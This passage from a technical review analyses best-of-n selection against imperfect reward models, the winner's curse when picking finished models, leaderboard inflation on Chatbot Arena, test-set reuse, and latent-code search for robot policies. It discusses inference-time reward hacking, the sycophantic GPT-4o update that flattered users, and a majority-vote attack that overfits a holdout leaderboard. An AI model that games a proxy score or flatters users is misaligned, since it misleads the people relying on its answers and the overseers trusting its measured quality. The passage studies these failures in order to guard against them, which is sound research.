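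The two curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over that range. They diverge beyond it: going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement seen across the whole experiment if √(log M) is right, and 74% if log M is right. On either curve, this hundredfold increase in data would add less improvement than the earlier 500-fold increase did, and a developer planning a budget would make much the same decision.

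The experiment supports the theory less directly than the close fits suggest. Every extra 300 comparisons came with a new prompt, so the effect of more labels is mixed with the effect of more varied prompts. The evaluation responses were never annotated, so all of the gain came from the proxy's ability to generalize, whereas the theory assumes that nothing is known about a response until it has been compared. The gold scores were also somewhat skewed instead of normal. The experiment does confirm the slow, roughly logarithmic growth.

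### From responses to policies

The same mathematics can describe a fixed family if each "response" is a finished policy. Every policy in the family is available, so p = 1, and M counts direct comparisons in which someone decides which of two policies is better. If the starting point is a random pick from N policies, no choice can use more than log N nats. The expected gain over a random pick is then at most

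σ √(2 min{log N, log(1 + 2M)}).

Suppose a company has 1,000 policies and pays for 50 comparisons. The number of policies sets a limit of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which allows a gain of up to 3.72σ. The number of comparisons sets a tighter limit of log 101, or 4.6 nats, which allows a gain of up to 3.04σ. Adding another 9,000 policies would not raise the tighter limit.

Fifty comparisons involve at most 100 policies, so the company cannot expect to gain more than 2.51σ, the expected maximum of 100 normal draws. How much of that it gets depends on the pairing. If it splits 100 policies into 50 separate pairs, it learns 50 winners but not how they rank against one another, and picking one of them gains only 0.56σ even if every label is right. If it compares every pair among 10 policies, which takes 45 comparisons, it finds the best of the 10 and gains 1.54σ. A knockout tournament among 51 policies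 also takes 50 comparisons and would gain about 2.25σ with perfect labels. But a tournament chooses its pairs based on earlier results, which the theorem does not cover, and a single wrong label can eliminate the best policy.

The company needs at least 500 comparisons to keep the data from being the tighter limit, because with fewer, some policies would never be compared. Comparing every pair would take 499,500. The theory gives only this wide range, and the amount needed depends on how noisy the labels are.

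Aouad and colleagues proved and tested their result for responses, so applying it to policies is an inference. The proof does not depend on what the items are, but it assumes that their true values are independent, so that comparing two policies gives no information about a third. Policies fine-tuned from one base model break that assumption. So does a preference model trained on tens of thousands of answers, which can score policies that no annotator has seen. With 50,000 such comparisons, the formula would make the family's size of 1,000 the tighter limit. That limit would be loose, because each comparison of two answers carries only a little information about two policies, and a scorer that consistently overrates long answers can fall far short of it.

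### Coverage and the two ways to lose

Aouad and colleagues limit the possible gain. Huang and colleagues instead ask how far best-of-n can fall short of a good alternative. Besides the ε√n term described earlier, their answer depends on coverage, which they measure with the coefficient

C = average, over responses y from the good policy, of π*(y)/π_ref(y).

Here π*(y) is the probability of response y under the good policy, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting distribution. If the good policy picks at random among the best 5% of responses, the ratio is 20 for each of those responses, so C = 20. A lower C means better coverage.

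Some loss is unavoidable whatever the selection method. For any method that draws responses and looks up their proxy scores, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which it loses at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on responses from the starting distribution. A rare good response and an overrated one have the same score, so the method can't tell them apart however many responses it draws.

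For best-of-n, if true values lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about

C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of not having drawn a good enough response, and the second is the cost of drawing overrated ones. The table gives both for C = 20 and ε = 0.01.

| Candidates scored | Cost of missing good responses | Cost of overrated responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
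| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest near n = 250. By n = 10,000 it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is worthless. If the scorer's error were half as large, the best n would rise to about 400 and the total would fall by 37%, from 0.24 to 0.15, whereas the unavoidable loss would fall by half. Best-of-n benefits less from a better scorer than an ideal method would, because it needs a large n to find good responses but can only protect against overrated ones by keeping n small. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of n avoids this penalty, though a regularized selection rule can.

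The penalty largely disappears under a stricter form of coverage, in which the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) stays within a fixed limit for every response. The loss from missing good responses then falls exponentially, as e^(−n/C), where C is now that limit. With a limit of 20, about 90 candidates bring the total down to 0.11. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition if the starting policy answers correctly reasonably often.

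A fixed list of policies can satisfy it too. Suppose that 5 of the company's 100 assistants are good enough. A random pick among those 5 has a ratio of exactly 20. If the company scores 20 assistants chosen at random, there is a 32% chance that it misses all 5. If it scores 50, the chance is 3%. Scoring more than 50 would improve coverage only slightly, and may add the assistant that the scorer overrates most.

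The right number of candidates depends on the scorer, so a number taken from someone else's system is a poor guide. Huang and colleagues used best-of-8,192 to choose answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics problems. Compared with unselected answers, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the weakest of four reward models and 13.1% higher with the largest.

### Average value or win rate

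Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Huang. The new analysis replaces average true value with win rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a random response from the starting policy, with ties counting half. It also replaces squared error with a ranking error, roughly the share of random pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order.

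One argument for the change is that preference data contains only comparisons. Multiplying every proxy score by 10 doesn't change which candidate best-of-n picks, but it increases the squared error, so squared error partly measures something irrelevant. And if nobody ever observes a numerical true value, the average true value is a somewhat artificial target.

Sriraman and Block prove that, under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in the worst case up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was originally. So if the scorer misranks a share ε of random pairs, the chosen response's win rate under the proxy differs from its true win rate by at most nε. This gap is one source of loss, and the other, as before, is missing good responses.

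The two papers' results are compatible because they measure different losses. Suppose selection gives a slightly better answer 90% of the time and a disastrous one 10% of the time. Its win rate is 90%, but the average true value may have dropped sharply. A disastrous answer loses one comparison, the same as a slightly worse one. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare responses whose true values differ greatly from their scores, and such responses have little effect on a win rate. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small ranking error does not guarantee a good average true value.

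Win rate is a reasonable target for a company that wants customers to prefer its new assistant to the old one, but the wrong target if a rare answer could cause serious harm. Even for win rate, a large n is a problem because the nε term grows with n. The guarantee is also loose in practice. For a scorer that misranks 5% of random pairs, nε reaches 1 at n = 20, and the bound is uninformative for any larger n. The result supports using best-of-n but doesn't give a value for n.

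### A scorer that looks good and chooses badly

Every result so far depends on how good the scorer is, and the usual ways of checking that can mislead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers. GPT-5 served as the judge and scored each answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many teams would accept. But when choosing the best of four, it captured only 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have achieved. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

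Most of the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and the scores and labels were high or low on the same prompts. These differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, but they don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

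Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In Landesberg's illustration, four answers have true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and its true value averages 0.74. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%. But in stricter best-of-four tests that accounted for all the extra comparisons, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

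Other judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but this is a rough guide. By the same analysis, capturing 25% of the improvement requires a correlation of 0.17, yet the GPT-5 judge had 0.27 and captured only 21%, probably because of its ties.

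Choosing among whole policies avoids part of this problem. Policies that answer the same questions face the same difficulty, and averaging makes ties on single questions matter less. The scorer's bias for or against each policy's habits remains, and Landesberg names judge bias as the main risk when ranking models.

Another of Landesberg's findings probably does carry over to policies. When he added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured improvement from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. A company could make the same mistake by checking its scorer on a family that includes 20 broken assistants. Any scorer would rank those last, so the correlation would be a poor measure of how well it ranks the top 10. The check should use only serious contenders.

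### Setting n

A developer can start with the smallest number of candidates, n, that is likely to include a good one. If a share s of candidates is good enough, n random draws include none of them with probability (1 − s)^n. For s = 5%, getting this below 10% takes 45 draws, or slightly fewer from a finite list. A developer who can't estimate s can get a rough figure by judging a few dozen random candidates by hand.

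The preference data then suggests an upper limit on the number of candidates. When people compare policies directly, including more than 2M policies is pointless. There is no such simple rule for a trained scorer, but one trained on only a couple of thousand comparisons may do little better than guessing, and scoring more candidates with it mostly wastes money.

The best n itself has to come from true values measured on a sample. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a method that needs only paired proxy scores and true values. It first converts each proxy score to its percentile u, written as a number from 0 to 1. The best of n random percentiles has the density n·u^(n−1), so if r(u) is the average true value at percentile u, best-of-n has an expected true value of

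∫ r(u) n u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the best n:

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

A computer can find the best n in moments. If no n gives a positive gain, the best choice is n = 1, which means not using the scorer. Khalaf and colleagues found this to be the case for some of the small proxies they trained on noisy labels.

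Suppose, for example, true value equals the percentile except in the top 1%, where it is zero. Expected true value is then 0.49 at n = 1, peaks at 0.81 at n = 9 or 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100. If the bad region is only the top 0.1%, the best n is about 31. In this example, the best n grows with the inverse square root of the bad share, so making bad responses ten times rarer raises it only about threefold.

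The example also shows how large the sample has to be. Best-of-n picks a response from the top 1/n of the distribution about 63% of the time. With 300 labelled responses, a bad region in the top 0.1% would usually not appear, and the estimated curve would keep rising past n = 31. A developer considering n = 100 needs either to label several thousand responses or to concentrate the labelling on the highest-scoring responses and weight them accordingly.

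Khalaf and colleagues state that expected true value has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the peak easy to find. This holds when r(u) has at most one turning point, but not for every scorer. Suppose responses between the 90th and 99th score percentiles and those above the 99.99th are worth 1, and all others 0. Expected true value is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 25, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000. Stopping at the first clear fall would miss the second rise, but it is still safer, because hardly anyone has enough labels to confirm the expected true value at such large n.

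For a list of finished policies, the sample is a set of L policies whose true values the company has measured. Rank them by proxy score from lowest to highest. If the company scores n of them at random, the policy in place i wins with probability

(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (L choose n),

because the other n − 1 must all come from the i − 1 policies below it. Take five policies with true values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 in that order. The winner's expected true value is 0.48 for n = 1, 0.55 for n = 2, 0.51 for n = 3, 0.42 for n = 4 and 0.30 for n = 5. The whole decline comes from the policy with the top score, so a company with so few measurements should find out what is wrong with that policy before it trusts the curve. It should also remember that it now knows the true values of these five and could simply take the fourth. The estimated n is useful only for the policies that it has not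 measured.

When the estimated peak is uncertain, choosing an n below it gives up little of the gain. On Gao and colleagues' curve, using half the KL of the peak keeps 91% of the gain. If the peak is at about 150 candidates, scoring 19 is enough to keep that much.

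## Picking among finished models and testing the winner

After scoring its candidates, a company has to decide whether the top scorer is good enough to deploy. The winning score is poor evidence for this, because the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good the model is. The same problem occurs on a large scale on public leaderboards for language models, where a developer can test many finished versions of a model and publish only the best result.

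### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The organisers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and rank the models by the resulting scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only their preferred variant's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

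The paper also simulates the benefit, using variants with an average score of 1200, but gives two conflicting results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in its list of findings, and about 50 points from 20 in its description of the simulation. Both can't be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 draws is higher on average than the best of 10. For normally distributed scores, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 implies one of 27. The simulated gain therefore depends mainly on how much variation is assumed, and neither figure was measured on the Arena.

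A small experiment on the real site gives better evidence. In March 2025 the researchers, most of whom work at the model developer Cohere, submitted one of Cohere's models, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the organisers. The identical copies scored 1052 (±21/22) and 1069 (±19/23), with four other models ranked between them. The figures in brackets are the distances to the two ends of the confidence interval. The researchers also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 (±18/23) and 1097 (±29/25), with nine models between them.

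If these are 95% intervals, each copy of the smaller model has a standard error of about 11 points. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. Publishing the higher score would overstate the model's performance by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the versions of the larger model is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably includes a real difference.

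LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the paper's conclusions in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The response gives slightly different scores for the identical copies, 1054 and 1069, and points out that their intervals overlap. LMArena also simulated identical variants based on real Arena votes and estimated that picking the best of 50 adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A short note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes the simulation.

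The 11 points fit the expected-maximum formula. The best of 50 equally good variants scores 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so an 11-point excess implies a standard error of about 5 points, close to what 3,000 votes should give. With the 11-point standard error in Cohere's test, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. The inflation from luck therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant receives before the developer chooses.

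Votes also keep arriving after a release, and these new votes had no influence on the choice. If the published score pools all votes, the inflation is proportional to the share of votes cast before the selection. An inflation of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to 6.6 points after 2,000 more votes, or to 1 point after 30,000 more. Counting only the votes cast after the release would remove it immediately. If more than 10 variants were in testing at the same time, LMArena plans to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. That would warn readers, but if the old votes still count, more than half of the inflation in this example would remain when the label was removed.

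### Winning votes without being better

*Feedback on Figure 7* also criticises the original simulation for mixing luck with real differences between variants. If one variant really is better than the others, a benchmark should help the developer find it.

The Arena can only show which variant voters prefer. Some variants win votes because their answers are more accurate, and others because their answers are longer, friendlier or more neatly formatted. Both kinds of lead persist as votes accumulate. Fresh votes average away the prompt-level errors e_ij from the opening section but do not reduce the habit-level error b_i.

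Singh and colleagues give some evidence that a model can improve at this kind of test without improving much elsewhere. They fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data while raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is judged by a language model, not human voters, so the experiment does not measure a gain on the Arena itself. It does show how much training on one kind of question can raise a score on that kind of question. Companies also collect such questions when they test models privately. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

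### The decision to release the GPT-4o update

With the sycophantic GPT-4o update described in the opening section, OpenAI chose between two finished policies, the model already in service and its proposed replacement. The favourable user results came from an A/B test that compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The main evidence against the update was that some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

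OpenAI considered holding the update back based on these impressions alone, but released it because the users in the test had liked it. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably have given the same answer, because the update's training and testing both favoured responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The A/B test used new conversations, which guards against luck, but it relied on the same kind of judgment as the training, so it could not independently check for flattery.

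This case shows that a vague objection from an experienced tester can contain information that a large positive average lacks. A single case cannot show that experts usually judge better than users, though. This one became public because the release went badly, and there is no matching record of updates that went well despite similar doubts.

### How to test a winner

Suppose assistant 37 has come first among the company's 100. The company should have people compare it with the current assistant on questions not used in the selection. New answers to the old 400 questions would not be enough, since assistant 37 may have won partly because those questions happened to suit it. With 400 fresh comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a true win rate of 55% would typically come out two standard errors above an even split. For a true win rate of 52%, the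 same margin takes 2,500 comparisons. The company should fix the number of comparisons and the pass mark in advance, and it should test the exact version that customers will get. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena does not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matches the one available to the public.

A different judge can catch habits that the original scorer overrates. If human judgments are too expensive, a second preference model could do the judging, but it helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. In the earlier example with 100 policies and an error variance of 1, the winner's score was 1.77 too high. If the second model's errors are equally large and have a correlation of r with the first model's, it will overrate the same winner by 1.77r on average, or about 0.89 when r = 0.5. For two models trained on the same comparisons, r could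 be close to 1, and their agreement would then add little evidence.

Expert reviewers can look for faults that no existing score measures. They should compare answers from assistant 37 and the current assistant without knowing which is which. They should look most closely at the answers the scorer rated highest, because its mistakes in a policy's favour tend to be most common there. The company should also decide beforehand what kind of objection will stop the release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches when qualitative evidence indicates behavioural problems, even if A/B results look good.

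### A corrected score

Until it has fresh results, the company can at least correct its existing score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a version of the shrinkage formula whose inputs a developer can estimate from results on individual questions.

Suppose the score is the percentage of the 400 questions on which the scorer prefers an assistant's answer to a fixed baseline answer. The 100 assistants average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and assistant 37 scored 56.3%. The company needs to know how much of the spread is due to chance in which questions were used.

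It can estimate this by comparing assistants with one another. Suppose that on 32% of the questions, one assistant in a typical pair beats the baseline and the other loses to it. The difference between their results on a single question then has a variance of about 0.32. Each assistant contributes half of that, 0.16, and averaging over 400 questions reduces it to 0.0004. The standard deviation due to luck is the square root, 0.02, or 2 points.

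The observed variance is 2.5² = 6.25 and the variance from luck is 2² = 4, which leaves 2.25 for lasting differences between assistants. The share of an assistant's lead that is likely to last is therefore 2.25/6.25 = 0.36, and the corrected score is

50 + 0.36 × (56.3 − 50) = 52.3%.

The lead over the family average drops from 6.3 points to 2.3. The ordinary standard error, which is 2.5 points for a score of 50% on 400 questions, is too large to use here. Part of it comes from the mix of easy and hard questions, which affects all the assistants alike and can't explain why their scores differ. Using it would make the entire spread look like luck and shrink the lead even further.

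The 52.3% is an estimate of the score the same scorer would give assistant 37 on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If the scorer overrates long answers, the correction doesn't remove that error, because it persists across questions. The correction shrinks every assistant's lead by the same fraction, so it doesn't change the ranking, unlike selection rules that penalise candidates with uncertain scores before choosing.

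Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models' rewrites of their own instructions. With 16 test items, the winning rewrites' apparent advantage exceeded their advantage on held-out items by 5.0 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.6 points. However, the shrinkage fraction was imprecise when estimated from a single run. The normal model also overestimated the winners' advantage when a few rewrites performed very badly, because such rewrites increase the spread without making the differences among the best ones more reliable.

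### Correcting a whole leaderboard

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct leaderboard scores without assuming a normal distribution. From a benchmark with N tasks, they draw m tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and rank all the models on this sample. They record how much higher the top model scores on the sample than on the full benchmark. They average this difference over 5,000 samples and multiply it by √(m/N), because chance affects scores less on a full-sized benchmark than on a smaller sample.

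The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because part of the gap between any two models is luck. Full-size samples would carry that luck over as if it were a real difference, which would make the order look too stable. Xu and colleagues draw m = N^0.9 tasks from a benchmark of N tasks, which gives 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.

The method was applied to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, using results for 173 models. Two models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model came first in 26%. The method put 13 models in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the benchmark results.

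A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. If 13 models were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be 3.0 points too high on average. But models tend to solve the same tasks, and they are not all equally good. An inflation of 0.9 points is less than the expected-maximum formula gives for two equally good, independent models, so the effective family size is below two.

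Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the leader's score depended more on the number of tasks than on the number of models. The correction was 3.07 points on Tau2 Airline, which has 50 tasks, for a leader chosen from 7 models. It was 0.54 points on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 tasks, even though the leader was chosen from 208 models. When candidates are closely matched, halving the inflation in that score takes about four times as many tasks.

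To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on one half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. For first-place models, the average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The check covers only luck with the tasks. It would not detect that a model had seen the tasks during training, because such a model would do equally well on both halves.

### Reusing one test set

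A company rarely tests only once. It scores some assistants, studies the results, changes a prompt and scores the new version on the same questions. Because each result influences what the company tries next, the scores are less accurate than if it had chosen every version in advance.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare the two cases. Suppose there are n test items, each with a result between 0 and 1, and a list of k policies that nobody has adjusted to those items. The probability that any of the k averages is off by more than ε is at most

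2k · e^(−2ε²n).

With 4,000 items, a single policy's score is within 2.1 points of its long-run average with 95% confidence. With 1,000 policies, all the scores are within 3.6 points of their long-run averages at the same confidence. For k policies and n items, the error scales as √(log k / n), so it grows slowly as policies are added.

This no longer holds once earlier results shape later candidates. If the company can respond to each result in one of two ways, k tests have 2^k possible histories, and each may end in a different policy. The company has tested only k policies but has in effect chosen from up to 2^k. Replacing k with 2^k inside the logarithm makes the error grow as √(k/n).

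Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches this rate. An attacker tries to guess 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and sees only the overall score of each attempt. They submit random guesses, keep those that score at least 50%, and take the majority answer for each label. The kept guesses are on average slightly more accurate than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. After 400 guesses the combined answer scores about 57%, and after 1,600 about 64%, though it would still be right only half the time on new items. Picking the single best random guess would give about 52% for 400 guesses and 53% for 1,600. A company could accidentally do something similar by merging the prompts of all the assistants that scored above average.

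The Ladder limits how much each test reveals. The organiser keeps a record of the best score so far and announces a new one only if a submission beats the record by more than a set step. Otherwise the participant sees the old record again. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.05, the record can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. This keeps the number of possible histories of announced scores manageable.

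Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions, n items and a suitable step, the error of the best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participants use. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k / n). With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, and leaving out constants, these bounds are 0.16 and 0.04, while the rate for unrestricted reuse, √(k/n), is 0.50. A suitable step is hard to choose in advance, so they also give a version that sets it automatically, in which an improvement counts if it exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the current best.

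In a simulation of the majority-vote attack, the automatic version of the Ladder gave a score with only a small bias, while the standard method of Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, gave a badly inflated one. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. Participants in that competition had hardly overfitted the test set, so this result shows only that the Ladder did no noticeable harm there. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

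### Automated search on a small test set

Programs that search for better prompts can reuse test items far more often than a person would. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study the scores developers report after such a search. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using two search methods and four budgets, then scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate set of questions. When they picked the best prompt on this set and reported its score from the same set, the result was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, averaged within each subject and search method.

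Not all of that is luck, because always taking the top prompt can be a real improvement over the rule behind the reference value. That rule picks a prompt at random, with only slightly better odds for prompts that score higher. A prompt that scores 40% is only 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 30%. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the top prompt on one part of the questions and scoring it on the rest, averaged over repeated splits. This lowered the reported scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points compared with using all the questions for both, which is a better estimate of how much luck contributed.

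The inflation is much larger when a search reuses only a few items. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction. They used the same selection items in every round and measured true accuracy on 600 others. In preregistered runs, searches that reused 16 items ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

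Some of the reported gains were entirely false. When the search started from an instruction that was already good, the average reported gains in runs with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but accuracy on the held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Using more items for selection made the reported scores more accurate but did not always lead to better instructions. On TREC, a question-classification task, going from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the real gain did not clearly increase. Hu and Tang also tried stricter acceptance rules, including one that required a rewrite to win again on a second half of the items. Over whole runs, these rules did no better than accepting every apparent improvement. Strict rules reject some harmful rewrites but also some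 useful ones.

Holding out a small set of items that the search never used worked reliably. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 such items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This increased the number of evaluations by a tenth in a run with 16 selection items. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

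### When the winner gets an update

After choosing assistant 37, the company may fine-tune it further and then have to decide whether to replace it with the new version. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the original selection questions can be useful for this decision. Luck probably inflated assistant 37's score on those questions, and the new version benefits from only part of that luck, so reusing the questions tends to understate the improvement. In the paper's experiments, the selected models' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average, and the measured gains from updates were 1.1 to 1.8 points too low.

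Reusing the old questions also takes fewer evaluations per paired result. The company already has assistant 37's results on them and needs to score only the new version, so 256 evaluations provide 256 pairs. On fresh questions it would have to score both versions, so the same number of evaluations would provide 128 pairs.

The test that Chen and Li use considers only the questions that exactly one version gets right. The new version gets b of these right, and the old one gets the other c right. If neither version were better, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss. The company accepts the update if the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses is at most 5%. With b = 15 and c = 5, that probability is 2.1%, so the update passes. With b = 14 and c = 6, it is 5.8%, so the update fails. Chen and Li prove that the chance of accepting an update that brings no improvement is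 at most 5%, even on the reused questions and even if the original candidates tended to make the same mistakes.

They tried the method in 224 cases in which a selected model then received an update. In 48 of these, the task was to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Half of the updates used balanced training data meant to help, and half used data likely to cause forgetting or overfitting. The reuse test accepted 22 of the 24 helpful updates and none of the others. A test on fresh questions with the same budget accepted 21 and none, so neither test was clearly more accurate. In 112 earlier cases, where every update turned out to help, a test combining reused and fresh questions accepted 99 and the fresh test accepted 86. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, so it is weaker evidence, but extra pairs should also matter most in these cases because the gains were harder to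 detect.

The guarantee requires answers graded only as right or wrong, questions drawn independently, and a training recipe that does not depend on the selection results. If the company reads assistant 37's mistakes on the old questions and trains the new version to fix them, the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't apply when the proposed replacement has the inflated score, as happens when the company compares assistant 37 with the assistant already in service, which did not take part in the selection. Reusing the old questions would then make a bad replacement easier to approve, so that comparison needs fresh questions.

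## Searching a continuous family through its latent code

A company can score every policy in a finite list. When a latent code z defines the family, there is always another code to try, and the company can use earlier scores to choose it. The search can only return members of the family, but an infinite family can include very bad policies that a random code would almost never produce.

Suppose a robotics company has a pretrained network that controls a walking robot. The company trains a preference model on people's choices between pairs of video clips of the robot, then searches for the latent code with the highest proxy score.

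### Turning a reward into a code

Networks of this kind are called behavioral foundation models. As the opening section described, each policy π_z is roughly optimal for the reward φ(s)ᵀz, where φ(s) stands for learned features of the state. Pretraining uses no task rewards. When someone later supplies a reward r(s), linear regression finds the code whose reward comes closest to it on the pretraining data:

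z_r = the z that minimizes E[(r(s) − φ(s)ᵀz)²] = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s) r(s)].

The policy for z_r needs no further training, so it is called the zero-shot policy. If pretraining worked perfectly and r is an exact linear combination of the features, this policy is optimal. Sikchi and colleagues describe two reasons why it usually isn't. The features may miss something that matters to the task, and the data may contain few of the states that earn reward.

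A small example shows the first problem. Suppose two features, moving and crouching, are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only when the robot does both. If the four combinations are equally common in the data, the regression gives z = (1/3, 1/3). The reconstructed reward is then 2/3 for doing both and 1/3 for doing either alone. Now suppose the robot can move while crouching only 45% of the time and stands still otherwise. That policy earns 0.45 under the true reward and 0.30 under the reconstructed one. A policy that always walks upright ranks higher under the reconstructed reward, with 0.33, even though it earns 0 under the true reward.

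The robotics company would have this error on top of the preference model's own errors. Regression discards whatever part of the score the features can't express. That part may be a mistake in the preference model or something people care about.

### ReLA and LoLA

Sikchi and colleagues asked whether the frozen family contains better policies than the one the regression finds. They wrote two search algorithms that start from z_r and change only the code, while the simulated body acts and receives the task reward.

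ReLA, short for Residual Latent Adaptation, relies on a critic, which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The pretrained model already supplies most of one. Its successor features ψ(s, a, z) predict the discounted sum of future features under π_z, so multiplying them by z_r gives the future value of the reconstructed reward. ReLA adds a small network for the rest:

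Q(s, a) ≈ ψ(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r + residual(s, a).

The algorithm runs the current policy with a little random noise added to its actions and stores what happens. It trains the residual network on these records, then moves z in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate for the policy's own actions. It then repeats these steps.

LoLA, short for Lookahead Latent Adaptation, trains no new critic. It keeps a normal distribution over codes, with its mean initially at z_r. For each update it resets the simulator to some state, draws several codes, and lets each one control the body for n steps from that same state. A code's result is the discounted reward it collected plus the pretrained model's estimate of what would follow:

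R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1) r_n + γ^n · (estimated future value).

The algorithm compares each code's result with the average of the others. If five codes earn 10, 12, 8, 15 and 5, the code that earned 15 is 6.25 above the average of the other four, so the mean of the distribution moves towards it. The code that earned 5 is 6.25 below the average of the other four, so the mean moves away from it. With γ = 0.98, the estimate of future value has a weight of 13% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 250, so at those lengths R is almost entirely reward that the body actually received.

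### Tests on 64 control tasks

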